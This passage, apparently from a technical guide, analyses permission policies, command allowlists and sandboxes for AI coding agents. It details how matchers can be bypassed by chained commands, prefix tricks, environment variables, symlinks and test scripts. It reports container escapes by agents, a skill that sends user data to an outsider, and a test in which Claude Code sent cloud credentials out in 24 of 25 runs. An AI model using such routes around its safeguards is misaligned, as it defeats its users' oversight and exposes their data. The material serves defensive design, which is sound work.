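Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, attach conditions to both sides of a call. They borrow the notation from Tony Hoare, who introduced it in 1969 for proving that programs are correct:

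{*before*} tool {*after*}

The tool runs only if the first condition holds. The runtime then tests the result against the second condition, and adds it to the agent's store of trusted facts only if it passes. For the clean-up, this could be:

```
before:  the folder exists, is not a release, and no build is running
call:    trash(folder)
after:   the folder is in the trash, and every release is still in place
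```

Liu and colleagues tested whether such conditions help agents finish tasks, but did not test attacks. With both kinds of condition, GPT-5.2's average success rate was 57.0% on three groups of tasks from MCP-Universe, a benchmark of real MCP servers. The rate fell to 52.5% without the conditions before a call, 46.2% without those after it, and 37.6% without either. On MCP-Universe, the conditions before a call rejected 17.6% of calls, and those after it rejected 11.8%.

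The larger effect of the second kind is consistent with *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which reports that agents in a separate benchmark recovered worst when a tool returned plausible but corrupted data with no error code. An agent has little reason to doubt such a result unless something else checks it.

A condition checked after a call can't prevent the call's effects, such as the deletion of a release. The check is still useful when the runtime can reverse the action, which is a good reason to permit moving items to the trash but forbid permanent deletion.

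Rules about tool names need a complete list of the tools and what each argument does, and the list goes out of date when a server adds an option. Rules about effects need a correct translation from calls to effects. A developer can write that translation once for a typed tool, but for a shell the runtime would have to work out what an arbitrary command will do, which is much harder. Conditions checked before and after a call need reliable facts, because a check against a wrong release list gives wrong answers.

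### Who should write the policy?

A tool's developer doesn't know which project someone will use it on, and the user may never have seen the tool's arguments. A model can read both the user's instruction and the tool definitions in seconds, and can write a new policy for each task, which few people would have the patience to do.

Combining their rules takes some care. Progent lets a company or developer write general policies that apply to every task. A call goes to the general policy first, and goes on to the task's policy only if no general rule matches. Shi, He and colleagues state that the combination can never allow more than the general policy allows. Their published procedure doesn't guarantee this. If the general policy has no rule for a call, the task's policy may allow it. What the task's policy can't do is override a general prohibition, and it can't withdraw a general permit either.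 A company that wants a firm upper limit should require both policies to allow the call:

*A*(combined) = *A*(company) ∩ *A*(task)

In *SkillScope*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how often permissions don't fit the task. They count a skill's action as over-privileged if it is of a sensitive type and either the user's request doesn't authorise it or the task doesn't need it. To test whether the task needs an action, they run the skill with and without it and check whether the run without it still does what the user wanted.

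One skill in the study was supposed to track a user's working sessions and graph them. When a user asked to see the graph, the skill also told the agent to collect network settings and command history and send them to an outside recipient. In other cases, whether an action is excessive depends on the request. Sending a report to a server is legitimate if the user asked to share it, but excessive if they asked for a summary on their own machine.

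Wu and colleagues found at least one over-privileged action in 6,590 (9.6%) of 68,312 public skills. This figure doesn't measure how often ordinary requests trigger those actions. A model generated the test requests from the skills, and models also judged what each request authorised and whether the second run was good enough. The method scored 94.53% on 200 human-labelled skills using F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms.

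The test of need can count a precaution as excess even when it is worth permitting. In the clean-up, the deletion can be completed without a backup. If the user didn't mention backups, a second run without one would probably pass, and the method would count the backup as excess.

Wu and colleagues also rewrote skills so that an over-privileged action ran only when the request called for it. This cut such actions by 88.56%, and the agents still completed every legitimate task in the test. But some of the new conditions are only sentences in the skill file, so nothing enforces them.

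The main objection to deriving a policy from the task is that any ambiguity in the instruction carries over into the policy. Shi, He and colleagues accept that a vague request can lead to permissions that are too broad. If a model reads "old" as "more than 30 days", it will write a rule that permits exactly the deletion it was going to make. The solver can prove that later policies are no wider than this one, but not that the user meant 30 days.

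Suppose the agent misreads "old" in one task out of ten, and the model that writes the policy does too. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong in about one task in a hundred. If the same model does both jobs and makes the same guess each time, both are wrong in one task in ten, and the policy catches none of the mistakes.

A derived policy can still rule out what the instruction plainly doesn't involve. No reading of the clean-up request requires an email or a payment, so a model can safely leave both out of the policy. Someone still has to decide what the wording leaves open.

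### A policy for the clean-up

The policy below follows the cautious order, with prohibitions first, then approvals, then permits. It describes effects, such as `trash` and `erase`, which the runtime must connect to its own tools. A lock file records the exact package versions a project uses. The numbered notes mark points the instruction doesn't settle.

```
who:      the clean-up agent, for user ana, until this task ends
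default:  refuse

project = /Users/ana/project      (full path, with links resolved)
server  = the company's package server                      [1]

release(f) is true if
    f is inside project/build/release
    or the release list names f
    or the release list is missing or unreadable            [2]

old_build(f) is true if
    f is inside project/build/cache                         [3]
    and Git does not track f
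    and f last changed more than 30 days ago                [4]
    and release(f) is false

locked(p, v) is true if
    the lock file lists package p at version v
    and the download matches the lock file's checksum

forbid  erase(files)      always
forbid  trash(files)      if release(f) for any f in files
forbid  install(p, v)     if it comes from anywhere but server

ask     trash(files)      if old_build(f) for every f in files;
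                          show every path and date
ask     install(p, v)     if not locked(p, v)               [5]

allow   read(f)           if f is inside project
                          and f is not named .env
allow   run("make test")  if the current folder is project  [6]
allow   install(p, v)     if locked(p, v)
                          and it goes into project/.venv
```

The rule against erasure may look redundant, because the policy would refuse erasure by default anyway. It is there in case someone later adds a broad permit, such as "allow any change inside `build`". The policy gives these answers:

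| Request | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trash `build/cache/2024`, unchanged for 60 days | Ask | Every file counts as old build output |
| Trash all of `build` | Refuse | It contains releases |
| Erase `build/cache/2024` | Refuse | The policy forbids all erasure |
| Run `make test` in the project folder | Run | A permit matches |
| Run `pytest` directly | Refuse | No rule matches |
| Install PyYAML at the locked version, into `.venv` | Run | The lock file lists it |
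| Install a newer PyYAML from the company's server | Ask | The lock file doesn't list that version |
| Install a package from a code-sharing site | Refuse | Wrong source |

The second row also covers the truncated path from the first section. The lock file lists the packages the project uses, which helps when an error message gives only a module's name. A module and the package that contains it can have different names. When PyYAML is missing, for example, Python's error message names the module `yaml`, and an agent that installed whatever package was called `yaml` might get something unrelated.

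Ana still has to confirm that the company's server is the right source [1] and that the release list is complete [2], because no rule can protect a release that somebody saved in `build/cache` and never listed. She also has to say whether old build files exist anywhere else [3], and whether "old" means unchanged for 30 days or left over from an earlier version [4]. File dates are a rough guide at best, since copying a folder can give every file in it a new date. She can wait to choose new packages until a test fails and the prompt shows a name and version [5].

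The last decision is whether `make test` may reset the database it sets up [6]. The policy can check that the agent runs this command, but not what the project's code does afterwards. A faulty test or a package's installation script could erase the release folder without making a tool call.

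## What does a command allowlist actually permit?

The clean-up policy permits one shell command, `make test`, and only in that exact form. Programmers need their agents to run dozens of commands with varying options, so most runtimes also accept patterns. How much a pattern permits depends on how the runtime matches it, which other rules apply, and what the program does once it starts.

### Five ways to match a command

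Suppose the programmer wants the agent to run `git status` without asking, but not `git push`. Git is a program that records a project's history. `git status` lists the files that have changed since the last recorded version, and `git push` sends recorded changes to a shared server. An allow rule for `git status` could use any of these methods:

- **Exact text:** the command must be `git status`, character for character.
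- **Text prefix:** the command must start with the characters `git status`.
- **Wildcard:** the command must fit the pattern `git status *`, where the star stands for any text. In Claude Code and OpenCode, this pattern also matches plain `git status`.
- **Word prefix:** the runtime splits the command at the spaces, and the first two words must be `git` and `status`.
- **Syntax tree:** a parser works out which separate commands the shell would run, and each of them must begin with the words `git` and `status`.

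In their simplest versions, these methods would permit the following:

| Command | Exact text | Text prefix | Wildcard | Word prefix | Syntax tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `git status` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `git status --short` | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `git status`, typed with two spaces | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| `git -C app status` | No | No | No | No | No |
| `git status-report` | No | Yes | No | No | No |
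| `git status && git push` | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| `git push` | No | No | No | No | No |

`git -C app status` is the same harmless query about a folder named `app`. No method permits it, because the option comes before `status`, and a matcher would have to parse Git's own options to find the subcommand. `git status-report` isn't part of Git, but Git would run any installed program named `git-status-report`. The text prefix method permits this command because it doesn't check where the word `status` ends.

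The row with `&&` is the most serious. Three of the methods permit the push because they accept anything after `git status`.

Matching a command's exact text is a cautious choice for allow rules but a poor one for refusals. An allow rule is dangerous when it matches commands its author didn't have in mind, whereas a refusal is dangerous when it misses commands its author wanted to stop. If an allow rule misses `git -C app status`, the programmer just has to answer an approval prompt. If a refusal of `git push` misses `git -C app push`, other rules may still permit the push.

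Anthropic similarly says that a refusal in Claude Code covers the form of a command that the model usually writes, but "isn't a security boundary around the program".

### How Codex and OpenCode read a command

Codex matches word prefixes. In the format that OpenAI's *Rules* describes, a rule for two harmless Git commands could look like this:

```python
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["git", ["status", "diff"]],
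    decision = "allow",
    match = ["git status --short"],
    not_match = ["git push"],
)
```

The inner list gives alternatives for the second word, and the last two fields are examples that Codex checks when it loads the file.

Matching a word prefix alone would not work well here, because an agent often passes the shell a whole script, so the first word is `bash` and the actual commands are inside a single string. Codex therefore splits the script into separate commands, but only if it consists of plain words joined by `&&`, `||`, `;` or `|`. It checks each command against the rules and applies the strictest result. The rule above permits `git status` but doesn't cover a push that follows it.

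If the script uses more advanced features, such as variables, loops or output sent to a file, Codex doesn't split it and treats the whole script as one `bash` command. `git status > report.txt` therefore matches no Git rule, although it is harmless. A rule that forbids `git push` doesn't apply inside such a script either, so the sandbox and the approval settings have to cover that case. A rule that allowed `bash` itself would permit every script that Codex doesn't split.

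That would be an especially bad rule in Codex, because "allow" there lets a command run *outside the sandbox* without a prompt. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the company allows common, benign commands this way for its own engineers, and blocks certain dangerous ones or requires approval for them.

OpenCode parses shell input into separate commands, then matches each one as text against wildcard patterns. Barbaste and colleagues found that it used tree-sitter, a widely used parsing library, with grammars for bash and PowerShell. OpenCode's *Permissions* still listed tree-sitter as the default in October 2026, with a replacement available as an experiment. In OpenCode's November version, the default is a built-in scanner for four kinds of shell. The rule format stayed the same, but the update may change how OpenCode reads some commands.

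The runtimes also differ in how they handle a command they can't interpret. Claude Code asks for approval, and it always asks if the command is longer than 10,000 characters. OpenCode returns an error and runs nothing. Either response is safer than guessing, though an error gives the user no chance to approve a legitimate command.

### The same name with a different effect

A parser can establish that the shell will start `git` or `find`. The program's behavior then depends on its arguments, configuration and environment.

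Whether a command is safe can depend on its arguments. `find` normally lists files, so Claude Code includes it among the commands that need no approval, but it also has an option that deletes every file it finds. In Claude Code, a `find *` rule doesn't approve a command with that option. Somebody at Anthropic had to know about the option and write an exception for it, and every other program with a harmless name and a harmful option needs the same work.

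What a Git command does can depend on configuration. A project can contain hooks, scripts that Git runs automatically at certain moments. Claude Code permits `cd` into a folder within the project and read-only Git commands, but it asks for approval when one command line does both, because Git might then run the new folder's hooks.

The environment is a set of named values that a program receives when it starts. One of them, `PATH`, lists the folders where the shell looks for programs, so it determines which file the name `git` refers to. When Claude Code checks a command against its allow rules, it ignores a variable set at the start of the command only if that variable is on a list of known safe ones. A rule allowing `npm test` therefore matches `NODE_ENV=test npm test`, but it doesn't match if the variable is not on the list. Deny rules match whatever the variable is, so setting one doesn't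 get a command past them.

Some programs exist to run other programs. Docker's `docker exec` runs a command in a container, and `devbox run` runs one in a prepared development environment. A rule that allows `devbox run *` therefore allows any command after those two words. Anthropic recommends writing a separate rule for each inner command, such as `devbox run npm test`.

### What does "npm test" permit?

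`npm` is the standard package manager for JavaScript, and `npm test` runs whatever the project has defined as its test. The definition is in a file named `package.json`:

```json
{
  "scripts": {
    "test": "node scripts/reset-db.js && jest"
  }
}
```

Here, `npm test` resets a database and then starts Jest, a testing program. An allow rule for `npm test` permits both actions, though neither appears in the rule. If someone later changes the script, the same rule will permit the new version.

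Let *s* be the state of the project's files when the command runs, and let *S* be all the states they could be in by then. The rule permits every effect in

⋃ effect(`npm test`, *s*), for all *s* in *S*

The size of *S* depends on who can edit the files. If only the programmer can, the rule permits running code the programmer has written. If colleagues can too, it also permits running code they send. If the agent can edit `package.json` without approval, *S* includes any script the agent might write there, and the rule for `npm test` is nearly as broad as a rule for the whole shell.

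Requiring approval for changes to `package.json` helps, but it covers only one of the files involved. Running the tests also executes the test files and the code they test, and an agent usually has to edit both to do its job. In practice, an agent that may edit code and run the tests can run any code that the surrounding boundary permits. The same applies to `make test` in the clean-up.

`npm test` is a poor candidate for Codex's allowlist. With Codex's usual settings, the tests can already run inside the sandbox without a rule, and adding one would move code the agent has just written out of the sandbox. If the tests need something the sandbox blocks, an approval prompt is safer than a permanent rule.

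### When two rules match

Suppose the programmer writes these two rules, in this order:

```
refuse  git push
allow   git *
```

Both match `git push`. The result depends on how the runtime settles the conflict, and so does the result if the first rule is "ask" instead of "refuse":

| Runtime | How it settles a conflict | Refuse push, then allow Git | Ask about push, then allow Git |
|---|---|---|---|
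| Claude Code | Refusals first, then ask rules, then allow rules | Refuses | Asks |
| Codex | Strictest matching rule | Refuses | Asks |
| Docker | Refusals first, then allow rules, then ask rules | Refuses | Runs |
| OpenCode | Last matching rule | Runs | Runs |

If the programmer reverses the two rules, OpenCode refuses the push or asks about it, while the other runtimes behave as before. Docker's order is easy to misread because a rule that refuses a command overrides the general permission, but a rule that requires approval doesn't.

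Letting the last matching rule win has the advantage that people can write exceptions. In OpenCode, refusing `git *` and then allowing `git status *` permits `git status` and no other Git command. In Claude Code, the same two rules block `git status` too, because an allow rule can't make an exception to a refusal. A programmer using Claude Code would instead leave out the broad refusal, allow `git status *`, and rely on the default for the rest.

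The disadvantage appears when the rules are in different files. OpenCode adds an agent's own rules after the shared ones, so a team can refuse `git push` for everyone and then lose that protection for one agent when someone adds "allow `git *`" to its settings. A custom subagent, a helper that the main agent starts, also uses its own permissions, which can be wider than its parent's.

OpenCode has separate policies for limits that must hold, and it applies them after the ordinary rules. They can block what those rules allow but can't grant permissions, so their place in the file doesn't matter. An organisation can set them centrally, and a project can't override them.

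Even where refusals override permissions, "allow `git *`, refuse `git push`" permits a great deal. GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use* gives this combination as an example for Copilot CLI, the company's command-line agent. The refusal is meant to prevent publishing, but the agent can still run `git clean`, which deletes files that Git doesn't track. With the right options, that includes build output, which may contain last month's release.

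### Defaults and permission modes

Most commands match no rule that the user has written, so the default often matters more than the list. Consider the clean-up command `rm -r build/cache`, which deletes a folder permanently, in five runtimes where nobody has added any rules:

| Runtime | What happens at the start |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | A second model reviews shell commands |
| Codex | The command runs inside the sandbox, which permits changes to the project |
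| OpenCode | The command runs |
| Copilot CLI | The runtime asks the user |
| Hermes | The command matches a list of dangerous patterns, and a second model approves it, refuses it or asks the user |

OpenCode allows actions by default. It is set to ask the user when no rule matches, but its built-in policy begins with a rule that allows every action on every resource, so a rule always matches. When Barbaste and colleagues examined the code in July, OpenCode asked before an agent accessed files outside the project. The current built-in policy lets the agent read and edit those files too, unless the user adds a rule to restrict this.

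According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, new interactive Claude Code sessions now start in auto mode, where a second model reviews actions in place of the user. Older versions started many users in Manual mode, which prompts the user before most edits, shell commands and network requests.

A mode can change what the same rules do. Suppose the programmer has allowed `npm test` and refused `git push`, and has no rule for `rm`. In four of Claude Code's other modes, the results would be:

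| Mode | `npm test` | `rm -r build/cache` | `git push` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Runs | Asks | Refuses |
| `acceptEdits` | Runs | Runs | Refuses |
| `dontAsk` | Runs | Refuses | Refuses |
| `bypassPermissions` | Runs | Runs | Refuses |

The `acceptEdits` mode approves `rm`, `mv` and several other file commands inside the working folder, as well as the text changes its name suggests. An agent in this mode could delete the release in `build` without a permission prompt.

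The order of Claude Code's checks explains the last row. Anthropic says Claude Code applies refusals and ask rules first, then the mode, and then the allow rules. In `bypassPermissions`, the mode approves almost everything before Claude Code checks the allowlist. If a developer allows only the `Read` tool and selects this mode, the agent can still edit files and run shell commands.

In `dontAsk` mode, by contrast, Claude Code refuses any action that would normally need a permission prompt, so the allowlist works much more like a limit. The agent can still take some actions that aren't on the list, because read-only commands and a few others never need approval.

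Rules that block a tool call apply in all of these modes, with one exception. A user can install an extension called a mod, which can approve tool calls. Unless the computer has centrally managed settings or the user has logged in through a Team or Enterprise account, a mod can approve a call that a rule blocks.

### Hiding a tool or refusing its calls

A runtime can also leave a tool out of the list it gives the model, rather than refuse calls to it. In Claude Code, a deny rule that names a whole tool, such as `Bash`, hides the tool from the model. A deny rule with a pattern, such as `Bash(rm *)`, leaves the tool visible and blocks matching calls.

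In Copilot CLI, `--available-tools` and `--excluded-tools` control which tools the model is offered, while `--allow-tool` and `--deny-tool` control whether a call to an offered tool may run. `--allow-tool` has no effect on a tool that the first two options have already removed.

The two pairs also settle conflicts differently. `--deny-tool` always overrides `--allow-tool`, even if the user has allowed everything. But if someone uses both `--available-tools` and `--excluded-tools`, Copilot CLI follows the list of available tools and ignores the exclusions, so if `bash` is on both lists, the agent still has it.

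Hiding a tool keeps a model from wasting turns on calls that can't succeed, which is the reason GitHub gives for the option. But Nemotron-3 30B kept calling tools that its runtime had removed. Hiding also gives the model no explanation, whereas a refused call can return a reason and suggest a permitted alternative.

Neither approach removes an ability that the shell also provides. If a user hides Claude Code's web-fetching tool, the agent can still download a page with a command-line program.

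### Should a runtime list what to allow or what to refuse?

The choice between an allowlist and a denylist matters more as software changes. In Codex, an administrator can list the permission profiles, or sets of access rights, that employees may choose. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, Codex then refuses every profile that isn't on the list, including any that future versions add. A denylist would need an update to block each new profile.

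Claude Code accepts a rule that refuses `Write(build/release/**)` but never applies it, because it checks the paths of all file changes against `Edit` rules. The rule appears to protect the release folder but doesn't, which is an example of the unnoticed gap that Saltzer and Schroeder warned about.

Still, a short denylist can be useful as an extra layer. Hermes has one that no setting can override, so it refuses the listed commands even if the user has turned off all approval prompts or explicitly allowed those commands. According to *Security*, the documentation from Hermes's maker, Nous Research, the list includes commands that wipe the whole file system, format the system's disk or start copies of themselves until the computer stops responding. Barbaste and colleagues counted twelve patterns on the list.

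The list works because almost nobody needs an agent to run these commands, and a person who needs to format a disk can do it in a separate terminal. But the list protects the computer, not the user's work. It can't include `rm -r build/release`, because running the same command on a different folder is a normal part of the job. Hermes also has a longer list of commands that need a review, which would catch that deletion unless the user has switched reviews off.

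Hermes users can add their own deny rules, which also apply when prompts are off. Hermes checks these rules against several cleaned-up forms of each command, and a rule against `sudo` also blocks its full path, `/usr/bin/sudo`. When Hermes blocks a command, it tells the agent not to retry or rephrase it, while Progent's default message encourages the agent to look for another way.

Nous Research warns that these Hermes rules don't fully interpret the shell and aren't a sandbox. They don't follow every variable, renamed program or script. Other agents have similar gaps. Paganini (2026) reports in *GuardFall Flaw Hits 10 of 11 Popular Open-Source AI Agents* that the security company Adversa AI surveyed eleven open-source agents in June 2026 and found incomplete command filtering in ten, mainly because the filters checked a command's text before the shell had interpreted it.

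### What a sound matcher must do

The remedy is to interpret a command as the shell will, and to admit when that isn't possible. In outline:

```
decide(text, folder):
    parse the text by the rules of the shell that will run it
    if the parse fails, the answer is "ask"

    for each command in the result:
        find the file that the program's name refers to
        find the real location of every path
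        apply the rules, or the default if none matches
        if any part is unknown until the command runs,
            the answer is at least "ask"

    return the strictest answer
```

If a command needs approval and nobody is available to give it, the runtime has to refuse the command. Hermes does this by default in scheduled and other unattended sessions, and when a prompt goes unanswered for five minutes.

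If the agent writes `cd build && rm -r cache`, a sound matcher follows the change of folder and checks `/Users/ana/project/build/cache`. A matcher that looks only at the second command might check for `cache` in the project folder instead. If the agent had used a semicolon in place of `&&`, the shell would attempt the deletion even if it couldn't enter `build`, so the matcher would have to check both places.

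The check also has to use the real location, because a symbolic link in one folder can lead to a file or folder somewhere else. A path that begins with `build/cache` can therefore end in `build/release`. For its file tools, Claude Code checks both the path the model gave and the location it leads to. An allow rule applies only if both match, while a deny rule applies if either does.

In a Claude Code rule, a path that begins with a single slash is relative to a folder that depends on which settings file contains the rule. A rule denying access to `/Users/ana/project/build/release/**` would therefore protect a folder that doesn't exist. The path needs two slashes at the beginning to refer to the actual release folder.

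A developer can avoid some of this work by giving the agent a typed tool that starts one program directly, with its arguments as a list. No shell reinterprets the text, and the matcher checks the same arguments the program receives. The developer still has to resolve the paths and know what the program's options do.

Even a correct check of a file's location can be out of date by the time the command runs, because another program might replace a folder with a link just after the check. Claude Code's file tools can guard against this by confirming the location again when they open the file. For a shell command, the shell and the programs it starts open the files, so the runtime cannot check again.

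The matcher also cannot check the programs that `make test` starts. The operating system handles every file they open and every connection they make, so it has to enforce any limits on those programs.

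## What must a sandbox enforce beyond the allowlist?

A program that `make test` starts can delete a file only by making a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A sandbox enforces its limits at that point.

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* (January 2026) calls for limits at this level because a runtime can't monitor or control the programs that a permitted command starts. Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that the limits also pass from each process to the processes it starts. Any shell, script or test that `make` starts therefore runs under the same limits as `make`.

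The previous section described what a rule for `npm test` permits as a union over *S*, all the states the project's files could be in. If *B* is the set of effects that the sandbox permits, the command can now cause at most

⋃ (effect(`npm test`, *s*) ∩ *B*) ⊆ *B*, over all *s* in *S*

The limit *B* doesn't depend on *S*. Whatever someone writes into `package.json`, the command can't do more than the sandbox permits.

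This guarantee covers only what the sandboxed processes do themselves. If one of them can send a request to a program outside the sandbox, that program acts with its own permissions, which is the confused deputy problem again. Docker, for example, accepts requests through a Unix socket, a channel between programs on one computer. Codex lets users give sandboxed commands access to such sockets, but OpenAI calls this an escape hatch and advises using it sparingly.

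### How does each mechanism restrict a program?

On Linux, a namespace gives a process its own view of part of the system, such as the folders, the running processes or the network. Bubblewrap is a program that sets up namespaces and starts a command inside them. If the view leaves out a folder, the command has no path to it.

With Landlock, a process gives up access to everything except a list of paths, and neither it nor its children can get that access back. The process's view of the filesystem doesn't change. The third Linux mechanism, seccomp, filters system calls by type. It can block a whole class of operation, such as creating Unix sockets, but it can't apply different rules to `build/cache` and `build/release`.

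On macOS, the runtime writes a profile of rules for Seatbelt, the built-in sandbox, and the kernel checks each operation against those rules. On Windows, every process has a token that identifies its user, and a restricted token adds a second access check to the usual one.

A container combines namespaces with its own set of files and installed programs, but it normally uses the kernel of the host, the computer the sandbox runs on. Some containers use gVisor, which handles most system calls in a separate program before they reach the host's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a microVM is a small virtual machine that starts quickly.

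| Mechanism | What it restricts | What it still shares with the host |
|---|---|---|
| Bubblewrap | Which files, processes and networks a command can see | The kernel and the real files in every folder it includes |
| Landlock | Mainly which paths a process can use | The kernel, the process list and the permitted files |
| seccomp | Which system calls a process can make | The kernel and all the files |
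| Seatbelt | File, process and network operations | The kernel and the permitted files |
| Windows restricted token | Mainly which files a process can change | The kernel and most readable files |
| Container | Files, processes and network | The kernel and any mounted folder |
| Virtual machine | Everything except what the host passes in | The hardware, the software that runs the machine, and any mounted folder |

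In March 2026, Help Net Security's *Breaking out* reported that AI agents could escape from containers that had well-known configuration mistakes, such as a writable host folder, but not from those where escape required exploiting a kernel flaw.

For the clean-up, the last column matters more than the choice of mechanism, because even a virtual machine doesn't protect a release if its folder is mounted with write access.

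### Which agents come with a sandbox?

Barbaste and colleagues compared the sandboxes of their eleven agents as of July 2026:

| Agent | Sandbox |
|---|---|
| Codex | Bubblewrap on Linux, Seatbelt on macOS, restricted tokens on Windows |
| Gemini CLI | The same three, with Docker, gVisor and another kind of container as alternatives on Linux |
| Claude Code | Bubblewrap or Seatbelt, if the user turns it on |
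| OpenHands | A container or a remote workspace |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | Docker, Singularity (another container system) or Bubblewrap, as configured |
| Hermes | Whatever the chosen container or remote machine provides, and nothing on the user's own computer |
| Pi | None built in, but extensions can add one |
| Mistral Vibe, OpenCode, Aider, OpenClaw | None |

The size of a project doesn't predict whether it has a sandbox. Hermes has about 642,000 lines of code and OpenCode about 578,000, and neither sandboxes commands run on the user's own computer. Hermes doesn't check commands against its list of dangerous ones when it runs inside a container, unless the user has mounted a folder from the host, because a deletion could then reach files on the host.

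According to OpenAI, Codex turns its sandbox on automatically in its default permissions mode. Anthropic says Claude Code's sandbox doesn't run on native Windows. Windows users can use the Linux sandbox by running Claude Code in WSL2, Microsoft's Linux environment for Windows. When a process in WSL2 tries to start a Windows program, WSL2 passes the request to the Windows host through a Unix socket, so the sandbox can block it only if the user has installed an optional seccomp filter.

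### "Write only in the workspace" on three operating systems

The workspace is the folder in which the agent may work, usually the project. In Codex's `:workspace` profile, commands can write there and in temporary folders, except for a few protected subfolders such as `.git`, which holds the project's version history. If *W* is the writable area and *P* the protected part of it, the policy is

write(*f*) is allowed ⇔ *f* ∈ *W* and *f* ∉ *P*

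Each operating system needs different machinery to enforce this line.

On Linux, Codex builds the view in layers. OpenOxide's *Platform Isolation*, an outside description of the code, gives the order. Codex first mounts everything read-only, then mounts the writable folders over that, and finally mounts the protected subfolders read-only again. In outline, for a project on a Linux computer:

```
bwrap --ro-bind /  /
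      --bind    /home/ana/project       /home/ana/project
      --ro-bind /home/ana/project/.git  /home/ana/project/.git
      --unshare-net
      make test
```

The last option removes network access. Swapping the second and third lines would make `.git` writable, because the writable mount would cover the read-only one.

On macOS, Codex generates a Seatbelt profile with the same exceptions. The files stay where they are, and the kernel checks each attempt to write. Changing the policy means generating another profile.

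Windows had no ready-made equivalent. Wiesen's team considered AppContainer, the native application sandbox, but it suits programs whose needs are known in advance, and a coding agent may run almost anything. Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine, separate from the user's project and tools, and it isn't available on Windows Home. Using integrity levels, which rank processes and files by trust, would have meant marking the project as low-trust, so any other low-trust process on the computer could have written to it.

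The team instead created an artificial identity called `sandbox-write`. Codex gives this identity permission to change the workspace and explicitly denies it permission to change the protected subfolders. It then runs commands with a write-restricted token, under which a write has to pass two checks:

write(*f*) is allowed ⇔ *U*(*f*) and (*E*(*f*) or *L*(*f*) or *M*(*f*))

*U* means that the user account running the command may write to the file. The other three mean that the group "Everyone", the current login session or `sandbox-write` may do so. A file in Ana's documents folder normally passes the first check and fails the second. But a folder outside the project that everyone can write to may pass both checks and stay writable from inside the sandbox.

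The first version of Codex's Windows sandbox ran commands under the user's own account. It restricted writes properly, but programs could ignore its network settings. Windows Firewall couldn't single out processes with the restricted token, so the current version runs commands under separate local accounts that the firewall can recognise. This requires an administrator's approval during setup. Codex also has to give the new accounts permission to read the user's files, because Windows accounts can't normally read each other's.

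The same sandbox settings can protect different files on macOS and Linux. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes the sandbox runtime, a tool that puts a whole program inside the boundary Claude Code uses for shell commands. The runtime blocks writes to certain configuration files in the project. On macOS, it checks for these files at each write, so it also protects those in a repository the agent downloads during the session. On Linux, it lists the files only once, at launch, so configuration files in a repository downloaded later are writable.

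### Resolve the path before deciding

When a sandboxed program opens a symbolic link, the kernel follows it and applies the limits to the actual destination. Replacing a folder with a link after the runtime's check therefore doesn't get a command past the sandbox.

But whoever writes the limits still has to resolve links. On a Mac, `/tmp` is a link to `/private/tmp`, and Seatbelt checks the resolved path, so a rule that permits `/tmp` has no effect. That mistake only blocks legitimate work. It is worse to check that a path begins inside the permitted folder before following its links, because the agent may then get access to something outside it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* therefore says to resolve links before validating paths.

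Relative paths need similar care. Codex rejects a rule inside a workspace if it refers to `../other-repo`, because `..` leads to the parent folder, outside the workspace.

### Protect files that other programs will run

A sandbox limits a program while it runs, but the files the program writes remain afterwards. If a sandboxed test changes one of the project's Git hooks, that hook will run with the user's full permissions the next time Git triggers it from the user's own terminal. The agent's settings files carry the same risk because they can define commands that the runtime starts and permission rules that it applies. The sandbox therefore has to keep the hooks and settings files read-only, even when the folder around them is writable.

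Codex's read-only `.git` folder also blocks `git commit`, because Git writes the new version there. The agent therefore has to ask before it commits. Anthropic's sandbox runtime protects only the hooks and the Git configuration file, so commits still work. This narrower protection is more convenient, but it lets a program inside the sandbox damage the project's history.

A coding agent writes code that someone will run, perhaps later and outside the sandbox, so no list of protected files can remove this risk entirely. For this reason, OpenAI advises treating changes to scripts, build steps and package-manager hooks as sensitive. Anthropic recommends reviewing every writable folder after an unattended run.

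### Limit reads and keep secrets out

A rule to "write only in the workspace" doesn't restrict reading. Codex's default mode can read files almost anywhere, and Claude Code's sandbox also permits most reads. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* warns that the readable files include `~/.ssh` and `~/.aws/credentials`, where programmers keep keys to other computers and cloud accounts.

An agent might read such a file even when no attacker is involved. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* gives the example of an agent that is asked to set up GitHub access and reads a password file to save the user a step. A network limit might stop a program from sending the password elsewhere, but the password is already in the text that goes to the model. Anthropic points out that isolation doesn't change what Claude Code sends to the model's provider.

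A programmer can deny access to the home folder and then permit the project. In Claude Code, the settings would be:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["~/"],
      "allowRead": ["."]
    }
  }
}
```

These settings apply to shell commands but not to Claude Code's own `Read` tool. A deny rule for `Read` covers both, because Claude Code applies it to the tool and adds the rule's paths to the sandbox.

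Codex can block reads of files that match a pattern, such as every `.env` file in a project. On Linux and Windows, it has to find the matching files before the sandbox starts. If a setting limits the search to three levels of folders, matching files below that level probably remain readable.

Secrets can also reach a program through its environment, which it normally inherits from the program that started it. Gemini CLI removes variables whose names contain words such as `TOKEN` or `SECRET`. A filter like this is a denylist, so it misses secrets in variables whose names contain none of the listed words, such as a password in `DB_LOGIN`. Keeping the secret outside the sandbox is safer. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, a separate proxy holds the user's GitHub token and gives the sandbox a credential with narrower access.

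The model itself may do little to protect a secret. In a test at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an employee to give Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but also asked it to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 repeated runs. The request came from its own user, so it had no obvious reason to refuse. Anthropic concludes that only the environment could have prevented this, by keeping the credentials out of reach or blocking the transmission.

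### What runs outside the boundary?

An agent can run its shell commands in a sandbox and still do a lot of its work outside. With Claude Code's sandbox turned on, all of these remain outside:

- the built-in tools for reading and editing files and fetching web pages, which follow permission rules instead
- hooks, here meaning commands that Claude Code starts automatically at certain moments
- MCP servers on the user's computer, including the commands that start them
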